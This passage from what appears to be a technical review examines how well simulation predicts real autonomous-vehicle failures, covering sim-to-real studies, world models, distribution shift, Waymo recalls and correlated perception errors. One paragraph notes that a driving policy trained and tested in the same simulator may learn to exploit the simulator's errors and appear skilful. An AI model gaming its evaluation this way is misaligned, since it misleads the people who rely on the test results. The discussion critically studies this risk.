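Simulation overstated the end-to-end system's failures in one scenario and missed them in another. In the hard scenario, the system failed every simulated run and no real one. The network had learned from real images, and the simulated images looked quite different. On a standard measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical, simulated and real views of the obstacles scored 0.21, while mixed-reality views scored 0.93. In the new room, the network completed every simulated run but left the lane in every real one, on average after 37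 percent of the track. The researchers think the simulator's visuals stayed the same, so the simulated runs did not reproduce the change of surroundings that confused the network in reality.

With the same network and the same car, the simulator was too strict in one room and too lenient in the other. Assuming that it always errs in the same direction would therefore not correct these results.

In the hard scenario, simulation also gave false confidence in the modular system, which had no failures in simulation and four in reality. To find the cause, the researchers switched off the obstacle detector and gave the planner the true obstacle positions. The system then completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones. The distance between the simulated and real paths, measured as the separation that remains when both are followed in order, fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25. The failures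 therefore came from perception. The detector found some obstacles too late in reality, while the simulated depth data were clean enough for it to find them in time. The researchers could not repeat this check on the end-to-end system, which has no separate list of obstacles to replace.

Eight runs per setting is a small sample. If the true failure rates in simulation and reality were equal, four failures among sixteen runs would still all occur in simulation or all in reality about 8 percent of the time. The researchers also repeated the real test until at least four runs had succeeded, so 4 of 8 is not an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. But mixed reality, which also uses real sensor data, produced four failures in eight runs with the same split of two crashes and two lane departures, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between simulation and reality.

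The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. With the same throttle commands, it travelled about 30 percent further. It turned equally tightly in both directions, with an average radius of 0.98 metres, whereas the real car needed 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 to the left. These errors are large, but they caused no failures once the planner had the true obstacle positions, probably because the modular system keeps checking its position and correcting its steering. An error in vehicle motion that looks serious by itself may therefore not affect the test result.

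Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removes most of the errors in motion because a real car carries out the commands. It did not help the end-to-end system, which still failed all five runs in the hard scenario because its input images were still simulated. For the modular system, some failures reappeared, but at a different obstacle than in real driving. Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every scenario. However, each mixed-reality run needs a physical car and takes as long as a real drive, so this method can't supply the thousands of runs that reinforcement learning requires.

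The experiment gives good evidence on the failure claim, but at a small scale. The car was a scale model, the obstacles did not move, there was no traffic, and the simulator's graphics were far from photorealistic. Any of these could have made the disagreement larger or smaller than it would be with a full-size car. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems with industrial simulators and full-size vehicles, though to a different degree. Neither driving system had a safety layer, so we don't know whether one would have prevented the four real failures. It might not have if it relied on the same late detections.

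### From the simulator to the test track

Comparisons using full-size cars are rarer because they are slow and expensive. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a detailed virtual copy of a Californian test site and ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, both in the copy and in a real Lincoln saloon at the site. Setting up one scenario took about eight people half a day.

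In the scenario, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated in the road and walked on. On the track, the pedestrian was a dummy on a motorised platform. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far it walked before stopping and how long it hesitated. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres. About 2 percent of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The researchers then picked seven cases and drove them on the track in 23 runs.

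Two of the seven cases had been unsafe in simulation. On the track, five of their eight runs were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. The other five cases had been safe in simulation, and 14 of their 15 track runs were safe too.

The second result is less reassuring when almost all cases pass in simulation, because even a small share of unsafe cases among them can amount to more failures than the simulator finds. Nearly 1,270 of the simulated cases passed. If one in fifteen of those would be unsafe on the track, the simulator missed about 85 failures, while only about 16 of the roughly 26 cases it marked as unsafe would be real failures. The true number of missed failures is probably well below 85, because the one unsafe run came from a case that the researchers had chosen for being close to the failing ones.

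The track runs also differed a great deal from one another. In one case, the closest distance between car and pedestrian was 4.8 metres in simulation but ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres in five real runs. Some of this spread came from the equipment, because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Some probably came from the driving software. In four of the six unsafe track runs, the apparent cause was that Apollo kept switching between giving way and going ahead. When it does this, a tiny change in timing can determine whether the run stays within the safety limit. The collision apparently happened because Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Perception errors, which caused the model car's failures, therefore seem to explain the collision but not most of the unsafe runs.

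This experiment supports a limited form of the failure claim. Simulation found dangerous cases efficiently for this car at this junction, since five of eight runs confirmed the danger. It was not accurate enough to certify the safe cases, and Fremont and colleagues concluded that they could not yet derive guarantees about the real car from simulation alone. Their software dates from January 2019, and both simulators and driving systems have improved much since then.

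In a newer comparison, agreement depended on the measure. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) reports that measures of the shape of a vehicle's path carried over directly from simulation to a real vehicle, while rates, such as how fast the vehicle rotated, carried over only after a correction for speed. The correction was needed because the real vehicle peaked at 5.6 metres per second and the simulated one at 12.8.

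The simulated peak sideways acceleration was between 3.5 and 11 times the real one, while the simulated peak roll (how far the body leans) was only about a tenth of the real one. The simulated vehicle's higher speed could explain part of the difference in acceleration. On the same curve, sideways acceleration grows with the square of speed, so the speed difference alone would produce a factor of about five. But speed can't explain the difference in roll, because the real vehicle was slower and should have leaned less. The simulator therefore models the body's response to turning incorrectly. Only a comparison of the two sets of measurements reveals this error, which would matter most in the hard evasive manoeuvres that a safety layer may call for in an emergency.

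### Repeated runs and rival simulators

Repeating a simulation with identical settings can give different results. Fremont and colleagues fed the timings measured in four track runs back into the simulator and ran each simulation five times with the same settings. The five paths were similar but not identical. The simulator always gives the same output for the same input, so the differences came from Apollo or from the timing of the messages between the two programs.

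Averaged over a whole drive, the repeated simulated paths differed from one another by 0.17 to 0.37 metres and from the real path by 0.90 to 1.39 metres. The gap to reality was between three and seven times larger than the simulator's own variation, so that variation alone can't account for it. A single simulated run could not have shown this, and it is weak evidence even about the simulator, because a case that passed once might fail the next time.

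Results can also depend on the simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite several studies in which the same driver-assistance system got different results in different simulators, and those results also differed from reality. Some researchers therefore use more than one simulator and trust the results on which they agree, as in SimFusion. But the simulators may share an error. For example, if two simulators both produced perfectly clean depth data, the modular model car would have passed all eight runs of the hard scenario in both, but this agreement would not have been evidence that the real car would pass.

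Such studies can also be weaker evidence about real driving if their reference is another simulation. In one line of work, researchers combine the predictions of two simulators, which they call digital siblings, and check them against a digital twin, a simulation of a small physical car. This check shows that the siblings can predict another simulator's results, but a separate test is needed to show whether they can predict how the physical car behaves.

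### Simulators learned from recorded driving

The model car's false alarm came from images that looked wrong, and newer simulators are designed to avoid this problem by learning the images from real recordings. One method, Gaussian splatting, represents a street as a very large number of small, semi-transparent coloured blobs. A program adjusts their positions, sizes and colours until the view from each camera position matches the image recorded there. It can then draw the street from positions where the camera never was.

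In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) compared simulated driving with real driving in a full-size Volkswagen Passat. They drove the car along 450 metres of a residential street in Munich with three bends and a row of parked cars. A neural network steered from the camera image, and a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h. They then rebuilt the street in the CARLA simulator and had the same network drive it twice, once with CARLA's ordinary graphics and once with images rendered by Gaussian splatting.

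With ordinary graphics, the simulated car failed all three runs before completing a quarter of the route, leaving the road twice and hitting a parked car once. With the reconstructed images, it completed all three runs, as the real car had done. The road layout, vehicle model and driving network stayed the same, so the ordinary graphics caused the three false alarms. This result, from a full-size car, supports the earlier finding that simulated images can mislead a camera-based system.

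Simulated and real drives agree less closely than the pass counts suggest, because two runs can get the same verdict even when the car drives quite differently. In the reconstructed street, the simulated car was outside its driving corridor at 67 percent of the measured positions, by half a metre on average, while the real car never left it. Half a metre may be harmless on an empty road, but it could cause a collision beside a row of parked cars.

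A more basic limit is that the real car never failed, so the experiment could not show whether the reconstruction reproduces real failures. A faulty simulator in which every system passed would have matched the three real results equally well. To test for false confidence, researchers need situations in which the real car fails, such as the new room in the model-car experiment, but they can't safely stage them on a public street.

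Reconstructed images also get worse away from the recorded path, and AETHER treats them as reliable only within two or three metres of it. A swerve into the next lance or an emergency stop on the verge may take the car outside that range. Safety layers make these manoeuvres when something goes wrong, so the images may be least reliable in the situations that matter most for testing them.

Building the simulated scene can also introduce errors. *Dash2Sim* (2026) describes a method that reconstructs scenes from dashcam videos of roadworks in 17 American cities. Anchoring the scenes with street-level photographs made many more reconstructions succeed, but it could shift a whole scene by 3 to 9 metres relative to the map. Traffic lanes are usually 3 to 4 metres wide, so a car could end up in the wrong lane or off the road. The usual accuracy measure doesn't capture this error because it first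 aligns the reconstructed path as closely as possible with the true one, which removes the shift.

*Dash2Sim* also checks whether good real-world driving gets a good score in the simulator. If a recorded driver passed through the roadworks without trouble but the simulation shows a collision, the reconstruction is probably at fault. This is an easy way to catch false alarms, but it can't detect a simulator that is too lenient, because that simulator would also give good drivers good scores.

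#### World models

A world model goes further than reconstructing a single street. It is a neural network trained on a huge amount of recorded driving to predict what comes next. From the recent sensor data and the tested car's action, it generates the sensor data for the next moment. The driving system reacts with a new action, and the cycle repeats. Because the model also predicts what other road users do, they can respond to the tested car, which they can't do in a replay.

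Baidu launched a closed-loop simulator, Apollo World, in November 2026 for its robotaxi service. According to *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* (Lucia, 2026), simulated cars and pedestrians react to the tested vehicle, the simulator feeds camera and lidar data back to the driving software, and a test can cover a complete trip rather than a single manoeuvre. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in the United States, also relies on closed-loop simulation. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this as the most realistic form of assessment.

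These are the companies' own statements, and their numbers mostly describe volume. Apollo World can generate up to 100,000 kilometres of simulated driving a day, according to *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). Waymo mentions tens of billions of simulated miles. These figures measure how much testing a company can do, but not how often a simulated crash or a simulated pass would happen on the road. If a world model makes other drivers slightly too polite, driving another billion miles in it will repeat the error.

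Baidu does not yet seem to treat simulation as a substitute for road testing. In Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026), the head of Baidu's world-model team says that each version of the driving model is still road-tested for an average of more than 700,000 kilometres, with a human safety operator on board, before it carries passengers. Baidu does this expensive testing even though Apollo World, at 100,000 kilometres a day, could simulate the same distance in about a week.

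Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that a learned simulator may match its recordings well but become inaccurate once the car does something different from what was recorded. They suggest checking new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time and agreement between sensors. For instance, a cyclist who disappears behind a van should reappear on the other side, and the camera and the lidar should show the same number of cars. Researchers can check both of these without a road test. The reactions of other drivers are harder to check, because no recording shows what they would have done if the car had braked. The only direct evidence comes from real cars that brake in similar situations. Recordings also contain few near-crashes, so a learned simulator has little data on the situations that matter most in a safety test.

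Another problem arises when a company trains and tests a policy in the same simulator, as Baidu does with Apollo World. The policy may learn to exploit the simulator's errors. For example, if simulated drivers always make room, it may learn to push into small gaps. This would pass as skilful driving in the same simulator, and only a test in an independent simulator or on a real road would expose it. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend keeping evaluation data separate from the data used to train or calibrate the policy or the simulator.

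*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study from NVIDIA, paired measurements from real drives with simulated measurements of matching situations, and used the simulated ones to estimate the real average more precisely. This works only if the two sets of measurements rise and fall together. The uncertainty shrank in the study's driving tests, so the simulated and real results were correlated to some extent. That doesn't show the simulator was accurate. A simulator that always reported half the real braking distance would be perfectly correlated with reality, and the measurements from real drives would correct the error in the estimate.

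### Do rankings carry over better than crash rates?

In principle, a simulator should rank driving systems correctly if its errors affect them all equally, but those errors often affect some systems more than others. Suppose that in 100 difficult real situations, system A would crash five times, four times because it detects something late and once because it plans badly, while system B would crash three times, always because of bad planning. A simulator that supplies perfect detections would remove four of A's crashes and none of B's, so A would appear three times as safe as B even though B is safer in reality.

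Something similar happened with the model car. In the hard scenario, the modular system did far better in simulation, with no failures in eight runs, while the end-to-end system failed all five of its runs. In reality the end-to-end system did better, with no failures in five runs, while the modular system failed four of eight. The simulator had helped the modular system by giving it clean depth data and hurt the end-to-end system by giving it strange images. In the new room, the two systems tied in simulation, but in reality the modular system completed every run and the end-to-end system completed none. This comparison covers only two systems, but the simulator ranked them incorrectly in both scenarios where their real results differed.

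There is more evidence on whether rankings carry over from one artificial test to another, but it is mixed. The four systems that Li and colleagues tested ranked in the same order with replayed traffic as with braking traffic, but open-loop scores are a poor guide to closed-loop ones. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, a simple network once matched the best open-loop results on a well-known dataset using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or other vehicles. When open-loop and closed-loop rankings disagree, it is mainly because some systems give up progress for safety, others do the opposite, and the two kinds of test reward these choices differently. Every safety layer also trades progress against safety, so how safety layers rank may depend on how much a test rewards reaching the destination.

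A high rank on one benchmark may reflect how well the developers tuned their model to it, which is another reason for caution. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), by the research group KE:SAI, reports that earlier driving models with fully public code and data either used a single benchmark or needed separately tuned versions for each one. The group released one policy that performs competitively on six benchmarks without such tuning. This is a better sign, but all six could still miss a problem that only a road test would reveal.

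For safe learning, the most promising comparison is between safety layers on the same policy, in the same vehicle and with the same sensors, because many of the simulator's errors would then affect all the layers alike. But the layers may depend on perception to different degrees. For example, one layer might let the car pass within a metre of other vehicles, while another requires three metres. With exact positions, neither causes a collision, and the first looks better because the car makes more progress. If the real sensors are sometimes wrong by a metre and a half, the first layer will allow crashes that the second prevents. A simulated ranking of safety layers is therefore of little use unless the test includes realistic perception errors, because the size of those errors can determine which layer ranks first.

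None of the physical tests described here put several safety layers on a real car, so the ranking claim remains untested for safe learning. The tests give even less support to a crash-rate claim, because researchers chose situations for their difficulty rather than how often they occur on the road, and drove each one between two and eight times in reality. In the model-car experiment, the simulated failure rate for the same driving system was 100 percentage points too high in one scenario and 100 points too low in another, so no single correction factor could have turned the simulated rate into the real one.

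## Which changes in conditions must a test include?

A simulated test can reveal a weakness only under conditions the simulator includes. If the simulated road never floods, no number of runs will show what the car does in a flood. Researchers can't simulate everything that might happen on a road, so they have to choose which changes to include, and knowing how changes differ helps them choose.

### Four ways to describe a change

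| Question | Answer | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| What changes? | Inputs | Low sun washes out the lane markings |
| | Traffic behaviour | Drivers leave smaller gaps in the rush hour |
| | Vehicle dynamics | Rain reduces the tyres' grip |
| | Meaning of a sign or rule | An officer waves cars through a red light |
| When? | Between trips | Roadworks begin overnight |
| | During a trip | A hailstorm starts halfway |
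| How? | Gradually | Brake pads wear down |
| | Abruptly | A lorry sheds its load |
| | Repeatedly | School buses return after the holidays |
| Can the system observe it? | Directly | Heavy rain shows in the camera images |
| | Only through its effects | Ice shows when the car brakes or steers |

Different changes break different parts of a safety layer. When the inputs change, the layer applies a sound rule to a wrong picture of the scene. When other drivers behave differently, its predictions of their movements fail. When the vehicle dynamics change, its estimates of the car's own movements are wrong. Tomashevskiy's filter, for instance, plans with a kinematic bicycle model, which computes the car's path from its speed and steering angle and assumes that the tyres never slip. FC-Goal requires a gap that depends only on speed. At 30 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second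 squared stops in about 56 metres. If rain halves the braking force, the car needs about 113 metres, but FC-Goal still requires the same gap.

When the meaning of a sign changes, the layer can have the scene, the predictions and the vehicle model right and still allow the wrong action. For example, a green light means go, except when an officer in the junction is holding up a hand. Statisticians call a change in the right response to the same observation concept shift. In covariate shift, the observations change but the right response to each one stays the same. Tomashevskiy lists both, along with label shift (a change in how often each outcome occurs), as kinds of change that future tests should study.

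Tomashevskiy's FC-Goal paper also describes an earlier survey that sorts safe-learning methods partly by how fast they adapt, from reactive to quick to proactive. Whether a method is fast enough depends on the change. A reactive method may cope with a rush hour that builds up over half an hour, but not with a load that falls off the lorry in front.

FC-Goal's calibration can adjust to gradual changes but responds late to abrupt ones, because it sets the size of its uncertainty regions from a sliding window of recent forecasting errors. Suppose the window holds 100 drives and the region should cover 90 percent of the errors. If an abrupt change makes every new error large, the region won't grow to the new size until about ten of those errors are in the window, so it will be too small for about the first ten drives after the change.

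Repeating earlier conditions also tests whether the system remembers how to handle them. In the robot experiments by Coursey and colleagues, the CPO method broke its safety limit again when an earlier task came back.

### A stronger dose or a new kind of change

To find out whether a system copes with unfamiliar conditions, researchers exclude some conditions from training and tuning and use them only in the final test. These can be a more severe form of a familiar change, such as heavy rain for a car trained in light rain, or a new kind of change, such as a flooded road for a car trained only on wet roads.

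Tests in heavy rain and on flooded roads should have different pass criteria. A good system keeps driving safely in heavy rain, perhaps more slowly, so the rain test measures how much rain it can handle. On a flooded road, the right response may be to stop or call for help, and the test checks whether the system responds sensibly to conditions outside its experience.

In most of FC-Goal's held-out settings, the context changes more often than it did during tuning, but the changes are of the same type. Tomashevskiy also ran the filter on three other road layouts. This is closer to a new kind of change, although it varies the shape of the road rather than the traffic or the weather.

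Tomashevskiy describes the unseen condition in the LILAC+ experiment only as held-out distribution shifts, so readers can't tell which type of shift it is. According to the main text, the experiment varied traffic density, driver aggressiveness and sensor noise, but the appendix lists density, relative speed and variation in the distance between vehicles. If the appendix list is complete, the experiment did not vary sensor noise.

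LILAC+ is also limited in which changes it can anticipate. Its predictor uses a fixed list of contexts, each a combination of traffic density, driver aggressiveness and noise. It can forecast dense traffic with aggressive drivers, but not a flood, because no context in the list represents one. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the constraints may be wrong when the predictor can't represent a change.

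Passing a test on one held-out kind of change is weak evidence that a system will handle another, since a car that stops for a flood may still ignore a police officer. Researchers can get somewhat stronger evidence by training on every kind of change but one, testing on the one they left out, and repeating until they have left out each kind once. This gives several tests on unfamiliar changes instead of one, though all the changes come from the researchers' own list.

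### Context that persists from trip to trip

The FC-Goal experiments control change with a single number *p*, the probability that the context stays the same from one simulated drive to the next. The probability that a context lasts exactly *k* drives, and the average number of drives it lasts, are

$$P(L=k)=p^{\,k-1}(1-p),\qquad \mathbb{E}[L]=\frac{1}{1-p}$$

A context therefore lasts 20 drives on average when *p* is 0.95, 3.3 drives at 0.70 and 2 drives at 0.50. At 1.00 it never changes. A drive in merge-v0 takes about eleven seconds, so at 0.50 the context changes on average every 22 seconds of driving.

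In these tests, the context changes only between drives. FC-Goal infers the context from the first few movements of a drive and keeps that estimate until the end. If the other drivers became aggressive after five seconds, the layer would go on using the old context for the rest of the drive. No value of *p* tests this case. The value of *p* does affect forecasting, since a forecaster that always predicts no change is right 95 percent of the time when *p* is 0.95 and half the time when it is 0.50.

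To test how the system reacts to changes during a drive, the simulator has to change the context between decisions. A drive with eleven decisions has ten points where the context can change. If the context stays the same with probability 0.9 at each point, about 65 percent of drives include at least one change (1 − 0.9^10). The researcher can then count violations in the first seconds after a change separately, since an average over the whole drive could hide them.

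### Did the change make driving harder?

Experimental psychologists use a manipulation check to test whether a treatment had its intended effect. A driving test needs one to show that the changes in conditions make driving harder. With the safety layer off, the system should perform measurably worse as conditions change more. If it doesn't, a low collision rate with the layer on is no evidence that the layer handles change.

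FC-Goal passes this check overall, since collisions without the filter roughly tripled across the sweep, but some steps fail it. For the PPO policy, the rise in collisions when *p* fell from 1.00 to 0.95 was smaller than the standard deviation across seeds. The step from 0.70 to 0.50 made little difference to collisions for either policy. CPSS fails the check in merge-v0, where the unprotected car crashed less at the highest level of change than with no change.

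Collisions may rise when traffic changes more often, even if the car has no difficulty with change. Suppose a car has finished learning and carries nothing over from one drive to the next. It collides in 2 percent of drives in light traffic and 20 percent in dense traffic. A test of 100 drives starts in light traffic, and from one drive to the next the traffic stays the same with probability *p* and otherwise switches to the other level. When *p* is 1.00, every drive has light traffic and the expected collision rate is 2 percent. When *p* is 0.95, about 45 percent of the drives are expected to have dense traffic, and the rate is 10.1 percent. When *p* is 0.50, it is 10.9 percent. The rate rises more than fivefold because the car meets more dense traffic.

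The same effect could explain some or all of the rise in the FC-Goal results. Frequent switching could also have made it harder for the policies to learn, which would be a real effect of change. To help separate these explanations, a researcher could run the same trained policy in each context without switching, average the collision rates in the proportions that occurred in the switching test, and compare that average with the rate under switching, since only the difference is due to change. Without this control, the FC-Goal sweep supports the mechanism claim for the mixture of contexts at each setting, but not the narrower claim that the filter protects against the change itself.

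### Floods and roadworks

Ordinary conditions can cause trouble on real roads. In 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis because of problems with flooded roads and freeway roadworks.

The flood recall began after an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but drove on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the cars' operational design domain, using weather rules and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where the flood risk was high. NHTSA required an amended report describing the final remedy. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta,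 San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and problems with cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026), so the interim restrictions were probably not enough.

The car had detected the water, so better detection alone would not have prevented this failure. In tests such as those of LILAC+, the layer reads the correct context from the simulator, but that helps only if the system also has the right rule for that context.

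Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Fox News. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the Bay Area events may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone or because it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

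If priorities were the cause, the failure needed roadworks and some other hazard together, so a test that changes one condition at a time would never produce it. Ten conditions that are each either present or absent make 1,024 combinations, which is already a lot to simulate properly. They make only 45 pairs, so testing every pair is a realistic minimum.

The thirteen events also happened on only three days. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closed ramp, so these events are closer to three independent observations than to thirteen. A simulation that places hazards at random and treats failures as independent would underestimate how many cars can fail in one day.

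All of Waymo's driverless vehicles had new software by 29 June. It improved the recognition of construction zones, changed the priorities and slowed the car when it might be in such a zone. But eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, and that three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones a few days later. California then barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Without the freeway mileage for spring and autumn, nobody outside the company can tell whether the June software made these events rarer.

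A second recall in November concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The officer's directions had changed the rules at the junction during the trip. To test for this, a simulation has to include an officer who appears, gives directions and is then hidden from the car.

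The recall reports don't describe Waymo's tests before release, so the failures can't be blamed on simulation. Waymo may have simulated such situations and seen its cars pass, or not simulated them at all. Either way, its evidence before release did not establish how the cars would behave. For the failure claim, the recalls document real failures but no matching simulated runs, so they can't show whether any simulator is accurate.

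The closed-lane events expose a problem with counting only collisions. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them, so a simulated test that counted collisions would have passed every one. A measure of clearance like FC-Goal's would also have missed them, unless a worker or a machine happened to be close. A test that includes roadworks therefore has to count each entry into a closed lane as a failure, even when the car hits nothing. The recalls are also compatible with a low crash rate. Rivers mentions Waymo's claim that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, which could be true even of a fleet that repeatedly drives into closed lanes.

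### When the driving system itself changes

A test measures one version of a policy. If the policy learns more or its developers update it, the old results are for a version that is no longer on the road.

Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA. On 20 August the company released a version that predicted the behaviour of other road users in a new way. The new predictions caused a fault when combined with an existing feature that kept the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that the behaviour appeared only with this release. The 100 million miles were driven on earlier versions, so they could not have revealed a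 fault that came from combining the new predictions with the existing feature.

Ordinary driving also revealed the fault slowly. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and the last car received the correction on 17 November. The fleet drove about two million miles a week, or roughly 18 million miles between those dates. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, about one per 1.5 million miles. A simulated encounter with a stopped school bus could have revealed the fault much sooner if it reproduced the conditions that triggered it.

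According to the recall report, Waymo successfully validated the correction before deploying it, but the report does not describe the method. In November 2026, NHTSA began to review whether the correction had been adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said that it had updated every affected car, according to Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. These later incidents may have a different cause, which NHTSA has not yet determined. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin from January. Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. This is only modest evidence of improvement, because the period includes the summer holidays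 and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices and reports it.

The simplest way for a developer to keep test evidence up to date is to freeze the software. Results for a frozen version stay valid as long as the roads, the traffic and the vehicle remain like those in the test. But freezing also preserves faults. If the August release had been frozen, it would have kept passing school buses.

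Most developers release new versions instead and can use regression testing, which means running each version through the scenarios that earlier versions had to pass. The scenarios survive an update, and so do the data on how often each situation occurs on the road. The results do not. The developer has to repeat the comparison with and without the safety layer, the ranking against other systems and the check for known failures. For the crash rate, there is a limit on how much can have changed:

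$$|P_{\text{new}}-P_{\text{old}}|\le\delta$$

Here *P* is the probability of a crash in a drive, and δ is the probability that the two versions act differently at some point in a drive under the same conditions. Drives in which they act identically end the same way, so only the other drives can change the crash rate. Suppose the old version crashed once in a million drives and the new one acts differently in one drive in a thousand. The new version could then crash up to 1,001 times in a million drives. The old version's mileage is therefore little evidence that the new one is safe until the developer has examined the drives in which they differ. Running both versions through the same simulated scenarios is a good way to find these differences, but it would have caught the school-bus fault only if the scenarios included a bus that triggered it.

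A third approach lets the policy keep learning on the road behind a fixed safety layer. As the policy changes, test evidence remains valid only if it holds for every possible policy, as does a proof that the layer blocks certain actions no matter what the policy proposes. A collision rate measured with one policy doesn't meet this condition, because the next version may get into situations where the layer can't prevent a crash. For example, it may learn to follow other cars more closely.

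Tomashevskiy tested FC-Goal with two learning algorithms and repeated the LILAC+ test with an alternative algorithm, which is some evidence that the layers don't depend on a particular policy. But all of these policies were meant to drive well. A harder test would pair each layer with policies designed to drive dangerously, such as one that always accelerates towards the car in front. If collisions stayed rare, further learning would be less likely to invalidate the result.

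The safety layer may change too. The LILAC+ procedure updates the context detector and the predictor along with the policy, and FC-Goal periodically retrains all three of its networks. The safety arguments for both layers depend on these parts being accurate, and an update could make them less accurate. For the evidence to stay valid, a developer would have to either freeze the learned parts of the layer and let only the policy adapt, or put every update of the layer through the same regression tests as a new release.

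## How realistic must sensor and perception errors be?

If a driving system misses a car in the next lane, its safety layer can approve a lane change into that car, and a fallback chosen from the same faulty estimate of the scene may be no safer. A test that supplies exact positions can't reveal this weakness, yet studies of driving policies usually assume ideal perception, according to *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025).

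Tests that assume perfect perception can miss many collisions. In *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran a real perception system on recorded lidar data and passed its output to a planner, the component that chooses the car's path. They then gave the same planner the true positions. No car drove the planned paths, so a collision means that a path would have hit another road user. The planner produced only 58 percent as many collisions with perfect perception as with real perception, so a test with perfect perception would have understated the number of collisions by 42 percent.

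Tests therefore need perception errors, but adding random ones isn't enough, mainly because real errors last.

### The same miss rate with very different risks

Suppose a car's detector processes ten frames a second and misses the vehicle ahead in 10 percent of them. If the misses are independent, the probability that the detector misses the vehicle in all ten frames of a given second is 0.1^10, or 10^-10.

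Now suppose that misses come in runs averaging five frames. A hidden vehicle then has an 80 percent chance of staying hidden in the next frame. The overall miss rate is still 10 percent, but the probability that the vehicle stays hidden for a given full second is

$$0.1\times0.8^{9}\approx0.013$$

This is more than 100 million times higher. In 10,000 simulated runs of eleven seconds each, there would be about 2,800 blackouts of a second or longer. With independent misses, the chance of even one such blackout would be about 1 in 11,000. A test with independent misses would therefore make the safety layer look far better than it is, because the layer would almost certainly never face the situation in which it is most likely to fail. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 30 metres during a one-second blackout, but only 3 metres during a single missed frame, after which the layer can correct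 the mistake.

Most driving systems also have a tracker, which keeps an object on record through short gaps in detection. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. With the miss rates above, the probability of fourteen consecutive misses is 10^-14 if misses are independent and about 0.0055 if they come in runs.

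Real detectors often miss the same object several times in a row because the cause of the miss persists. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that detection depends mainly on hidden features of the object and its surroundings. For instance, a dark car in deep shade is just as hard to see a tenth of a second later. The paper models this persistence with a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one, as in the calculation above.

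A miss rate is hard to interpret without the time between observations. Merge-v0 gives the policy one observation per second, so a single miss hides a car for a second. The true probability of a car being hidden for that long is about 0.013, so independent misses at a rate of 10 percent would make the layer look worse than it is.

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how the timing of detection gaps affects a car driven by Baidu's Apollo software. In simulation, the car followed another vehicle to a red light while the researchers varied how often Apollo detected the vehicle and how long the gaps lasted. Raising the detection rate above about 75 percent prevented no further collisions. The length of the longest gap mattered much more, and even a car with a low detection rate could avoid a collision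 if the gaps were short enough.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) compared lasting and intermittent perception errors at a simulated junction. In each of 18,356 runs, a car had to cross a one-way street through a gap between five vehicles that had right of way. About half of the runs had an added perception error. The simulator set whether the error was present about every 15 milliseconds for intermittent errors and once per run for lasting ones. At a setting of 10 percent, an intermittent error affects a tenth of the moments in every run, and a lasting error affects every moment in a tenth of the runs, so the average amount of error is the same. Lasting errors multiplied the odds of a crash by 3.86 and intermittent ones by 2.34. The difference is much smaller than in the calculation above, probably because intermittent errors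 can still disturb the car's choice of gap.

### Four places to introduce errors

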